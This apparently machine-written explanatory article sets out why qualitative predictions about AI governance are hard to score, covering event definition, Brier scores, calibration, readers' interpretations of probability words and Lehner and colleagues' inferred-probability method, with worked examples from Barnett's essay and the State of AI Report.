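# Why qualitative predictions about AI governance are hard to score, and how to make them scoreable

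## What a prediction needs before it can be scored

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and promises through which governments, companies and international bodies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. People who write about the risks of AI also predict how governance will go, mostly in ordinary sentences. They say, for example, that governments will ignore the danger, or that they will regulate AI much as they regulated earlier technologies. These are *qualitative predictions*, statements about the future that have no numerical probability and often no date. Scoring a prediction means deciding afterwards whether it came true and then measuring how good a forecast it was. Often nobody can decide whether a qualitative prediction came true, because it leaves out details that scoring requires.

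Acts of governance differ greatly in legal force. Statutes bind companies directly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the European Union's AI Act began imposing duties on providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and in September California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols. An executive order instructs the president's agencies, and a successor can revoke it, as the Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on safe AI in early 2025. ETO's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026) summarises a newer order, from June 2026, directing officials to design a framework through which developers give the government access to certain frontier models (the most capable ones) for up to 30 days before release.

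Other acts are voluntary. An article on the legal site Lawfare describes two from 2023: seven AI companies made safety commitments at the White House in July, and 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk at a British summit in November. Summits have continued to produce texts. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian in June 2026. Governments also run institutes that test models. The law firm K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) reports that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had begun to sign voluntary testing agreements with developers by May 2026. The last category is company policies, the safety rules that a developer writes for itself.

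Predictions about AI governance range between two extremes, both described in the late 2023 essay *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. The essay complains that stories about AI catastrophe usually assume a humanity "asleep at the wheel", and cites a scenario by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn in which the public forgets alarming AI accidents as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. The essay instead predicts that substantial regulation will probably arrive by default, and that it will grow stricter as systems grow more capable.

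### Why anyone would keep score

The disagreement affects advice about where to spend money and careers. The essay treats the events of 2023 (the Biden order, the British summit, hearings in Congress) as evidence against the pessimists, and partly on that basis urges people who work on AI risk to worry less about whether regulation happens and more about whether it is any good. If the judgement that the pessimists were wrong came from a loose reading of vague predictions, the advice loses much of its support.

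Psychologists who study forecasting have found the same problem in other policy debates. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) observe in *Forecasting Tournaments* that failed predictions rarely weaken confidence in the theories behind them, because forecasters can say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. They propose tournaments in which rival camps assign probabilities to the same questions in advance. A camp that keeps losing must either admit its mistakes or explain them away in public, which gets harder with each round. Tetlock had already collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found the experts overconfident. The American intelligence community later sponsored a tournament that compared research teams on more than 200 questions about world affairs.

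### The four ingredients

A stranger can score a forecast only if it has a defined event, a probability, a date and a *resolution source*, meaning the document, dataset or body that settles whether the event happened.

Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to check that an event is clearly defined. A question passes if a clairvoyant who has access to every future newspaper and instrument reading, but has no judgement of her own, could answer it without asking what it means. Ronald Howard's 1988 paper *Decision Analysis* recommends the test as a way to make sure that people know what they are talking about. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, give "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a question that does poorly on the test. Even "war" is hard to pin down, because countries now seldom declare one.

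"Will the United States regulate AI?" fails too. American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, but in December 2026 Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, still described the three serious frontier AI bills in Congress as proposals. The clairvoyant knows all of this but cannot answer until someone tells her whether state laws count. More everyday questions fail in the same way. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling food made from a cultured animal product for under $100. When the bet came due in 2021, nobody could say what "regularly sell" or "restaurant" meant, and the parties needed an arbiter.

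A prediction needs a probability because, without one, a grader can only mark it right or wrong. A forecaster who thought a treaty was barely more likely than not would then get the same mark as one who was sure of it.

A prediction needs a deadline so that it can turn out false. Without one, "Congress will pass a licensing law for AI" could come true on any future day but could never be scored as false. The choice of deadline can also change the answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system that wrote 1,499 questions about late 2025, many of them on regulation and public policy. They noticed that when the question was whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, the answer was almost always no. A longer deadline might well have changed many of those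 answers to yes.

A prediction can be scored wrongly, or not at all, if the source chosen to resolve it doesn't report what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it, so the question resolved as "no". Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their questions by hand and found three that could not be properly resolved because the data were missing. A government shutdown had stopped one data series, and the permitted sources for the other two questions did not publish the figure. They estimate that Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8% of them.

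The choice of source matters in AI governance because counts of laws depend on who does the counting. Stanford HAI counts a large bill with several AI provisions as one law, includes a state law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and warns that its 2026 figures may differ from those in the 2025 edition because the method changed. A forecaster who predicts that "the number of AI laws will double" therefore has to name the dataset and the edition. A forecaster could name AGORA, ETO's database of more than 1,000 AI laws and policies, as the source for the text of particular measures. Metaculus also asks question writers to say what happens if the chosen source stops publishing.

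A prediction's event, date and source can fit into one sentence. For example, Bosse and colleagues generated the question of whether, by 31 December 2025, the EU will publish in the L series of its Official Journal a regulation on end-of-life vehicles that sets a binding minimum of recycled plastic for new vehicle types. A forecaster has only to add a probability.

The 2023 essay on the social response to AI comes closer to this standard than most writing on AI governance. It gives a probability of 60–90% that the United States will adopt, before 2035, safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. It also lists examples of such requirements and links to a question on the prediction site Manifold that specifies the conditions further. The essay's own wording still has two weaknesses. "Sensible" requires judgement, which the clairvoyant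 lacks, and the probability is a range rather than a single number.

### The Brier score

Once a forecast has all four parts, the usual measure of its quality is the Brier score. For yes/no questions the formula is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time. The range in the essay's forecast shows why a single number matters: if the regulations arrive, 60% scores 0.16 and 90% scores 0.01, while if they do not, the scores are 0.36 and 0.81.

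The squaring has a purpose. The meteorologist Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

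She can't change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term disappears only when her forecast q equals her belief p, so honesty gives the best expected score, which is the lowest. If she believes the probability is 0.8, she expects a score of 0.16 for reporting 0.8 and 0.20 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. On that measure, the same forecaster would expect 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and 0.20 for claiming certainty, so she would get a better expected score by exaggerating.

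Brier acknowledged an old objection to all such schemes, that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful ones. In AI governance the objection usually concerns warnings, because a person who warns of an unlikely disaster seems bound to look foolish when it does not happen. Under a proper score, though, a 10% warning receives a penalty of only 0.01 if the disaster does not happen. If it does happen, the penalty is 0.81, against 0.98 for a forecast of 1%. A forecaster who believed the chance was 10% but wrote that the disaster "will" happen would receive a penalty of 1 if it did not, assuming "will" is read as 100%.

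Published scores can be compared only after checking which convention each one uses. Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, puts a minus sign in front of the score, so higher is better.

### Calibration, and why one outcome settles so little

A forecaster is *calibrated* when stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. In Kolassa's example of 64 forecasts, events with a forecast of 75% happened 9 times out of 12, as they should. But events with a forecast of zero happened 2 times out of 8, when they should never have happened.

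A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Suppose ten of twenty bills pass. A forecaster who gives every bill a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who gives 100% to the ten that pass and 0% to the ten that fail, but only the second helps a legislator tell which bills will pass. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, calls the first type a fence sitter. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second, because it rewards sorting likely events from unlikely ones as well as calibration. *Calibeating* (2022) splits the score into a part for each.

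Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. If an event forecast at 80% doesn't happen, the forecast may have been poor, or it may have been good and the less likely outcome occurred. Say one analyst gives a bill a 70% chance of passing, another gives it 60%, and the bill passes. The first analyst gave that outcome only seven-sixths the probability that the second did, which is little reason to prefer the first. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

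Telling a better forecaster from a worse one can take hundreds of questions. MacKay compares an imaginary forecaster who knows every true probability with one who is always ten percentage points off, on questions with true probabilities near 50%. The worse forecaster comes out ahead about 16% of the time over 100 questions and about 2% of the time over 400. Nikos Bosse's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (2023) reaches a similar result by simulation. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a standard significance test detected the gap less than half the time. MacKay himself won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup prediction tournament by an average of 0.002 per match over 64 matches. He reckons that a margin of about 0.02 would have shown real superiority, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

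Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about governance rarely are. One American election can settle a dozen forecasts about agencies, executive orders and summits at once, and those forecasts may then provide little more information than one or two would. The forecasters must also have answered the same questions, because people who choose their own can get better scores by picking easy ones, as *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes. A commentator who has made five or six checkable statements about AI policy over a decade does not have a record in this sense, whether or not the statements came true.

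### One sentence, four gaps

Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that "governments will soon get serious about dangerous AI," an invented but typical example. Two fair-minded people grading it in December 2026 could disagree without either getting the facts wrong. One might mark it true, citing the EU's duties on model providers, SB 53, and Hashim and colleagues' report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The other might mark it false because Congress has not passed any of the three frontier bills and much of the rest depends on the goodwill of companies.

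| Ingredient | What the sentence offers | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined event | "get serious", "dangerous AI", no named government | Each grader picks a different event, and a lenient one gives partial credit for a summit declaration |
| Probability | "will" | Readers must guess a number: a miss costs 0.98 if the author meant 99%, and 0.49 if the author meant 70% |
| Date | "soon" | The prediction cannot fail, because its author can always ask for more time |
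| Resolution source | none | Each side brings its own list of laws, and nobody has the authority to choose between them |

The author could easily add a date and a source, and supply a probability in a minute. Defining the event is harder, because "get serious" could mean a statute, a budget, a change of tone or all of these, and the author may never have decided which.

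## Vague wording: unclear events and unclear certainty

A prediction can be vague about what will happen, about how sure its author is, or about both. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) quotes a 2006 forecast from Stratfor, a private intelligence company: "The Iranian nuclear program crisis likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down." The event is vague because, after a negotiated settlement, each side could say that the other had backed down. The certainty is also vague, because readers differ over how high a probability "likely" means.

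In the Brier score, (f − o)², vague certainty leaves the forecast f unknown, and a vague event leaves the outcome o unknown. A vague event usually makes the score more uncertain. If graders agree that a forecaster meant 80% but not on whether the event happened, the score could be 0.04 or 0.64. If they agree that the event happened but not on whether the forecaster meant 60% or 85%, the score could be 0.16 or about 0.02.

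A forecast with a probability is still hard to score if the event is vague. Matthew Barnett posted his essay on the social response to AI risk on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden's executive order on AI. One reader replied with a forecast of about 40% that by late 2025 respected AI safety people "from different camps" would clearly indicate that the order had been largely unhelpful or disappointing. The reader gave a probability and a rough date, but didn't specify who counts as respected, what the camps are, or how many people would have to speak up.

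Writing on AI governance is full of vaguely defined events. "Meaningful regulation" implies a threshold without defining it. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that grades its own forecasts, predicted in 2024 that leading AI companies would make "meaningful changes" to how they collect data once lawsuits began to reach trial. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists this as a hit, citing Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and OpenAI's payments for content. A sceptic could object that a settlement pays for data the company already has and need not change what it collects next.

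"Taken seriously" describes an attitude, and people infer attitudes from different evidence. In the discussion under Barnett's essay, one reader listed the people at the Bletchley summit, including the American vice-president and the heads of the biggest AI companies, and concluded that it was hard to claim the world wasn't taking AI safety seriously. Another reader called the summit's declaration "super vague" and doubted that much dedicated work would follow. They disagreed about what counts as taking AI safety seriously, so no further news from the summit would have settled the question.

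"Binding" is vague even though it is a legal term. Statutes and executive orders bind different people, and a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. A forecaster who predicts "binding rules on AI" has to specify who must be bound and by what date.

### What readers hear in "likely"

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked in the CIA office that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers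 ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent's remedy was a table that tied five expressions to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and so on down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. He never got the intelligence agencies to adopt it formally. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by Wark that appeared alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

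Later studies found the same spread among other readers. Lehner and colleagues cite work by Ruth Beyth-Marom from the early 1980s in which readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. Tetlock and colleagues write that "might happen" can mean anything from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context. The largest open dataset comes from an online quiz by Adam Kucharski, who asked people to assign percentages to 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers of 5,174 people. For five of the phrases, the table below gives the median answer, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the Brier penalties that the two ends of that range would produce.

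| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of readers | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "will happen" | 100% | 91–100% | 0.01 to 0 | 0.83 to 1 |
| "likely" | 75% | 60–85% | 0.16 to 0.02 | 0.36 to 0.72 |
| "realistic possibility" | 60% | 25–80% | 0.56 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.64 |
| "could happen" | 40% | 15–60% | 0.72 to 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| "unlikely" | 20% | 5–30% | 0.90 to 0.49 | 0 to 0.09 |

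The range for "likely" is narrower here than in Beyth-Marom's study, perhaps partly because the table drops the most extreme answers at each end. The people who took the quiz were mostly native English speakers and highly educated, so the general public may well disagree more.

Even with that sample, a forecaster who writes that a treaty "could happen" and then sees it happen might deserve a penalty of 0.16 or of 0.72. "Realistic possibility" is worse because, as Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the British government officially defines it as a 40–50% chance, yet the median reader in his quiz put it at 60%. The 75% that Kent's table gives for "probable" is exactly the quiz median, but he used "improbable" to mean about 30%, and the median reader now takes it to mean 10%.

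Rewording a forecast as a double negative can also change the probability it conveys. Readers in Thimons' table put "likely" at about 73% and "unlikely" at about 19%, on average. By those averages, "regulation is likely" conveys a 73% chance of regulation, while "it is unlikely that there will be no regulation" conveys 81%, though the two are logically the same kind of claim. A grader who paraphrases a forecast before scoring it can therefore unintentionally change the score.

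Language models don't solve this problem. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions of likelihood. The models ranked the expressions much as people do, but differed from people most on "possible", which they put at 51% on average, compared with 37% in a pooled set of 20 human studies. The human average describes rather few of the people in those studies, because they tended to split into two groups, some reading "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%.

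Asking forecasters years later what probability they meant by "likely" is also unreliable. Lehner and colleagues expect that forecasters who wrote "fair chance" will remember having meant a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did.

### "Reasonable-looking regulations"

Barnett's essay is vague about both events and certainty, though it openly tries to fix both problems. Its broadest prediction is that "governments will overwhelmingly adopt reasonable-looking regulations to stop the most salient risks". His example of such a risk is an untimely AI coup, in which AI systems seize power.

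Each of the main phrases has several natural readings, and different facts satisfy them.

| Phrase | Possible reading | What would satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "reasonable-looking" | A legislator or newspaper reader would recognise it as a safety rule | A duty to disclose safety protocols, as in California's SB 53 |
| | It resembles the rules for aircraft or medicines | A regulator that must approve a model before release |
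| | AI safety researchers would have written something like it | Compulsory tests for deception, with power to block a model that fails |
| "most salient risks" | The risks that the public notices most | Rules on deepfakes or fraud |
| | The risks that worry security officials most | Rules on models that could help with bioweapons or cyberattacks |
| | AI systems seizing power, as in Barnett's example | A duty to test for, and guard against, loss of control |

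A grader who takes the first reading of both phrases can easily mark the prediction true, because China had rules on deepfakes before Barnett posted and such rules have not been controversial. Under the last reading of both, the prediction is true only if governments require tests for deception and stop models that might escape control. US federal law did not come close to meeting that standard, since Congress had not passed any of its three frontier AI bills by December 2026.

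"Overwhelmingly" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nearly all governments will regulate, that the few governments with leading AI companies will, or that most of the rules that appear will look reasonable. Under the last reading, the prediction could come true even if only three countries had any rules.

"Salient" is also vague, though less obviously, because nobody has said how to measure it. Governments tend to regulate the risks that people are talking about. If a grader decides which risks were salient by looking at which ones governments regulated, the prediction can't turn out false. The grader would need a separate measure, such as an opinion poll, and would have to decide whether to use a poll from 2023 or from the year of grading.

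The rest of the essay narrows the choice a little. Barnett concedes that regulations will sometimes fail to achieve their stated objectives, and that even aggressive action might do little about the risk of extinction if it is badly designed. A critic therefore can't mark him wrong just because the rules don't work. But he also expects sensible regulations of roughly the kind that mainstream AI safety researchers on the forum LessWrong would choose if they ran policy, which is a much higher standard than looking reasonable to a newspaper reader. A friendly grader and a hostile one can each cite the essay to support the standard they prefer.

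He is also unclear about how certain he is. He "suspects" that governments will sympathise with many of the worries about AI, "predicts" that they "will" adopt regulations, and calls broad safety regulation "by far the most likely scenario". Most readers in Kucharski's quiz would put "will" above 90%. "By far the most likely scenario" could mean less than 50%, since a scenario with a 40% chance is by far the most likely if the others have 10% each.

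Barnett saw the problem and offered his more precise forecast, the 60–90% chance that the United States adopts "sensible requirements for uncovering deception" before 2035. He lists what he has in mind:

- testing a model rigorously in a simulation;
- altering its weights so that it behaves as if drunk, then interrogating it;
- having a separate "lie detector" model judge its answers;
- examining its internal workings for hidden motives;
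- making many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one exposes the others.

His range rises to about 75–94% if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, arrives before 2035.

This is much better because it specifies the country, the deadline and the subject of the rules, and it excludes some weak events that could have counted as successes. For example, a voluntary testing agreement between a company and a government institute is hard to describe as a requirement. Several questions still need answers before anyone could score the prediction.

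The most important ambiguity in Barnett's forecast is whether a state law counts. "In the United States" could mean federal regulation or any regulation within the country, and in 2025 most American lawmaking on AI happened in the states. If California required deception tests in 2030 and Congress did nothing, one grader could mark the forecast true and another false.

The wording also leaves the legal form open. If a president issued an order on deception in 2032 and the next president revoked it, as happened to Biden's order, the rules would literally have been adopted before 2035, even though none remained in force at the deadline. A law might also require developers to publish any deception tests they run without requiring them to run tests, and graders could argue over whether that is a requirement "for uncovering deception".

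Finally, someone still has to judge what counts as "sensible". The list of methods helps, but Barnett introduces it with "such as", so a test that isn't on the list might count, and a weak version of a listed test might not. The fuller conditions in his Manifold question are a better basis for scoring his prediction than the sentence in the essay.

Several of these gaps are easy to close. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a question about 2026 that resolves according to Metaculus, counts both laws and executive orders, but only federal ones, so a California law would not qualify. It defines a safety requirement as one "intended to prevent material harm" from a system's general capabilities or potential for misuse, such as compulsory risk assessments or incident reporting. The requirement must also apply to a private entity that develops or deploys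 AI. Someone still has to judge whether a rule was intended to prevent material harm.

### "Limited progress"

The State of AI Report's 2023 forecast pointed in the opposite direction from Barnett's: "We see limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments." A year later, the report graded this a hit, explaining in one line that the commitments from the Bletchley summit and the follow-up Seoul summit in May 2024 remained voluntary and high-level.

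The forecast was about progress *beyond* voluntary commitments, so a grader has to look for things that were not voluntary commitments. That explanation covers only two sets of voluntary commitments that stayed voluntary, which is little evidence of whether anything else happened.

The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI was an obvious candidate. The Council, a human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union and has more members, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, the month before the 2024 edition of the State of AI Report came out.

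The case for grading the forecast a miss starts with its wording. The authors contrasted real progress with "high-level voluntary commitments", and a treaty is the standard example of an international commitment that binds states once they have joined. Countries outside Europe could sign this one, and the United States did. Treaties also take years to negotiate. If opening one for signature counts as only limited progress, it is hard to think of anything that could have proved the forecast wrong within twelve months.

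A grader could also reasonably score the prediction as a hit. A country that signs a treaty does not have to carry it out until the country has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force, which could hardly have happened within a month. The Council of Europe is a regional body, so a grader might not count its treaty as "global" governance. And the prediction was for *limited* progress, not none, which easily fits one treaty that no country yet had to obey.

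The forecast should probably count as a hit, because "limited" allows for some progress and the treaty had not yet changed anyone's obligations. But the forecasters deserve little credit, because their sentence fitted two precise forecasts about equally well in 2023. The first, that no binding treaty on AI would open for signature within a year, would have been wrong. The second, that no such treaty would enter into force within a year, would have been right. A reader of the 2023 report could not tell which one the forecasters meant, and they may not have considered the question themselves.

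The forecast is also vague about certainty because, like the rest of the State of AI Report's predictions, it gives no probability. If the predicted event happens, a reader who takes "we see" to mean near-certainty will give the forecast a penalty near zero, while a reader who thinks the authors were 65% sure will give it a penalty of 0.12.

### The defence of loose wording

Vague wording in forecasts is often deliberate. Lehner and colleagues report that people who write forecasting documents argued vigorously, in conversations with them, that demands for clarity would stop them from saying what they meant. For example, "backing down" conveys that Iran's leaders will accept something worse than what they have said they want, which a list of permitted centrifuges doesn't convey. Many of these writers also disliked numerical probabilities, which they thought gave readers a false impression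 of precision.

Kent met the same resistance in the 1950s and called his opponents "poets". One of them accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". The poets liked phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds without stating them. Kent regarded this as fudging, but he admitted that the poets had one good argument, that many readers would miss a precise meaning however carefully a writer expressed it.

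Psychologists have since tested that argument, at least for probability words, and their results count against it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ranges for those words by 32% on average. When the official range followed the word in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the overlap rose to 66%. Putting the definitions in a separate table, or in a box that appeared when readers pointed at the word, did not help much. In an earlier study of climate reports, readers opened such a table only about one time in eight.

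The words may not be needed. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, ran an experiment with 1,202 people and found that a numerical range alone conveyed the intended probability as well as a range combined with a word. Both did better than the word alone. The two experiments show that readers can take in a forecaster's numbers, which the poets doubted, although this is unsurprising when the numbers are printed in front of them. Neither experiment shows that the numbers were good forecasts.

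A range also addresses the complaint about false precision. Barnett's 60–90% shows that he doesn't have an exact figure in mind, but it is far less ambiguous than "likely". A scorer can use the midpoint or compute the score at both ends. Kent proposed using "possible" on its own in the rare cases when a forecaster has no idea of the odds, so readers would know there was no estimate to score.

Mandel and Irwin note several studies in which people preferred to state probabilities in words but receive them as numbers. They also cite Beyth-Marom's suggestion that experts may choose words partly because words are harder to check.

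The defence is much stronger for events. In the discussion under his essay, Barnett invited critics to propose concrete predictions that would capture their disagreement with him. One offered several rough forecasts, including one about how many Americans would call AI the most important issue in 2028. Barnett replied that he was less interested in forecasting opinions, and that a low figure would not show that regulation was weak. He wanted to predict how strict, good and broad the rules would be. The critic doubted that anyone could find satisfying objective definitions for those qualities. Barnett mostly agreed, but thought making a precise prediction was still better than making only vague ones, which he considered the more common and more serious mistake.

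People can sensibly discuss how strict a country's AI rules are, even though no single statute or statistic is equivalent to strictness. A forecaster who replaces "strict regulation" with "a licensing law by 2030" is therefore predicting something somewhat different, and may be wrong about licensing but right about strictness.

A precise question can't carry the whole meaning of a vague one, but a forecaster should still name a case that would clearly count and one that clearly wouldn't. Barnett could keep the word "sensible" and specify that a federal statute requiring developers to run deception tests would count, while a country still relying on voluntary agreements at the end of 2034 would not. Some cases would still be unclear, but far fewer than before. The State of AI Report could have done the same in 2023, when the Council of Europe was already negotiating its treaty. It only needed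 to add whether a treaty that countries had signed but not yet ratified would count as more than limited progress.

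## Scoring vague forecasts by inferring probabilities

Lehner and colleagues devised a way to score published predictions that don't state probabilities. Several people read a document containing the predictions and estimate how probable its author thought each event was. Other people, who haven't seen the document, judge whether each event happened. The average of the readers' estimates for an event, called the *inferred probability*, is used as f in the Brier score, (f − o)², and the judgement of whether the event happened is used as o.

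The researchers tested the method on intelligence forecasts about foreign politics, which are about as loosely worded as most predictions about AI governance.

### How the method works

The scorer first writes a statement for every future event the document mentions, following *Rules for Composing Event Statements* (2011). She keeps the author's words even where they are unclear, adds a time span if the document has none, and removes every expression of probability. For example, a 2006 American intelligence estimate described new jihadist networks with anti-American agendas as "increasingly likely to emerge". This became the statement that there will be such networks between April 2006 and April 2007.

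The rules handle conditional claims badly. The same estimate argued that greater pluralism in Muslim countries would ease some of the grievances jihadists exploit. The scorer has to split this into separate statements, including one that pluralism will increase and one that grievances will ease, although the estimate predicted neither. Lehner and colleagues meant to leave out events that depend on other events, but these statements still reached the people who judged outcomes. A commentator's claim that a serious accident would push governments to regulate AI could easily be split in the same way.

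Next, several readers receive the document and the list. The *Reader Instructions* ask them to imagine working for a policymaker who insists on numbers, and to give each event a probability from the author's perspective, regardless of their own views. An answer of 50% means the author considers the event as likely as heads on a fair coin. Readers can leave an event blank if they cannot interpret it.

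The outcome raters work separately and never see the document. They receive the list, rewritten in the past tense, and mark each statement on a five-point scale from true to false. The middle option is "I don't know", and *Group 1 Instructions for Establishing Ground Truth* asked raters who chose it to say whether they couldn't establish the facts or found the forecast too vague. Each rater could spend up to eight hours on research.

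This is called blind rating. A rater who knew that Stratfor had predicted that Iran would back down might interpret "backed down" more broadly or narrowly to suit her opinion of Stratfor. The instructions therefore warned raters that the forecasters had expected some of the events and not others, without revealing which. But the blinding was incomplete, because the statements kept the forecasters' wording. One statement was that the UN Security Council took "no substantive punitive measures" against Iran in 2006, and any rater could guess whether the forecaster had expected that. In AI governance, a statement such as "governments slept through the danger" would also reveal the forecaster's camp.

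Once the raters have finished, the scorer calculates accuracy as for any numerical forecast. Lehner and colleagues mostly used the mean absolute error, the average distance between probability and outcome. They chose it because it is easy to understand, and said they were not claiming it was a proper score.

### "Major driver"

A 2007 intelligence estimate on Iraq judged that the involvement of outside actors was "not likely to be a major driver of violence or the prospects for stability". Lehner and colleagues derived two events from this sentence, both covering January 2007 to July 2009. They kept the undefined phrase "major driver" and left the raters to decide whether they could use it.

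| Event | Readers' probabilities | Average | Raters' verdicts | Absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside actors will not be a major driver of violence in Iraq | 0.80, 0.85, no answer | 0.83 | false; don't know | 0.83 |
| Outside actors will not be a major driver of stability in Iraq | 0.80, 0.85, no answer | 0.83 | true; don't know | 0.17 |

The researchers scored an event if one rater gave a definite verdict and the other did not contradict it. Both outcomes in the table therefore depend on what a single person took "major driver" to mean. If the rater who marked the claim about violence false had also been unable to answer, the results would have omitted one of the largest errors in the estimate. The researchers did not score events on which the two raters contradicted each other, such as whether Turkey had eliminated a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq.

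The readers had much less trouble judging how certain the claim was. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) reports that five readers inferred fairly similar probabilities from the forecast about violence, between 70% and 85%, even though one of the two raters couldn't tell whether the forecast had come true.

### The test on 14 documents

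Lehner and colleagues applied the method to nine Stratfor forecasts, three from the military publisher Jane's, and the public summaries of two US National Intelligence Estimates. The documents yielded 237 events. Three people read all 14 documents, and three more read the two intelligence estimates.

The three main readers' answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.702, which means that about 70% of the variation came from differences between events and the rest from disagreement between readers. Some of that disagreement was systematic. One reader's probabilities averaged 0.711 and another's 0.619, so an author's score depends partly on who reads the text.

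When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. But about 61% of the scored events turned out true, and two people who guessed "true" that often would agree about 53% of the time by luck. Lehner and colleagues calculated that 79% agreement would be expected from two raters who are each right 88% of the time, since 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79. Correcting for errors of that size hardly changed the results. The correction assumes that raters err independently, but two raters could agree on a wrong verdict because both had overlooked the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

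The raters' verdicts settled 187 events, of which 115 had happened and 72 had not. The other 50 were left out of the scoring, and these probably included many of the vaguest predictions.

### Large errors, fair calibration

The mean absolute error was 0.356. Giving every event a probability of 50% would have produced an error of 0.5, and giving every event 100% would have produced 0.385, only slightly worse than the documents' error. The probabilities readers inferred also differed too little between events that happened, which averaged 0.744, and events that didn't, which averaged 0.517.

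Calibration looked much better. Lehner and colleagues grouped the events by inferred probability, rounded to the nearest tenth, and counted how many in each group had happened. At the 0.9 level, 41 of 51 events happened, or 80%. Across all levels, the average gap between the inferred probability and the actual frequency was 0.11. The gap was roughly 0.15 in an earlier study in which political experts stated their own probabilities for well-defined events.

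The two results are compatible because authors choose which predictions to publish. They leave out the obvious ones, which waste space, and they prefer to write about what will happen than about what won't. As a result, 61% of the inferred probabilities fell between 0.7 and 0.9. Imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who publishes only the predictions she considers 75% likely. Three-quarters of them come true, each with an error of 0.25, and the rest fail, each with an error of 0.75. Her mean absolute error is

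0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

which is worse than the 0.356 that the real documents scored. Lehner and colleagues concluded that error scores reveal little about documents of this kind, and that calibration is the more useful measure.

The same selection happens in AI governance. People rarely write essays to make near-certain predictions, such as that Congress won't ban computers next year, even though these predictions would score very well.

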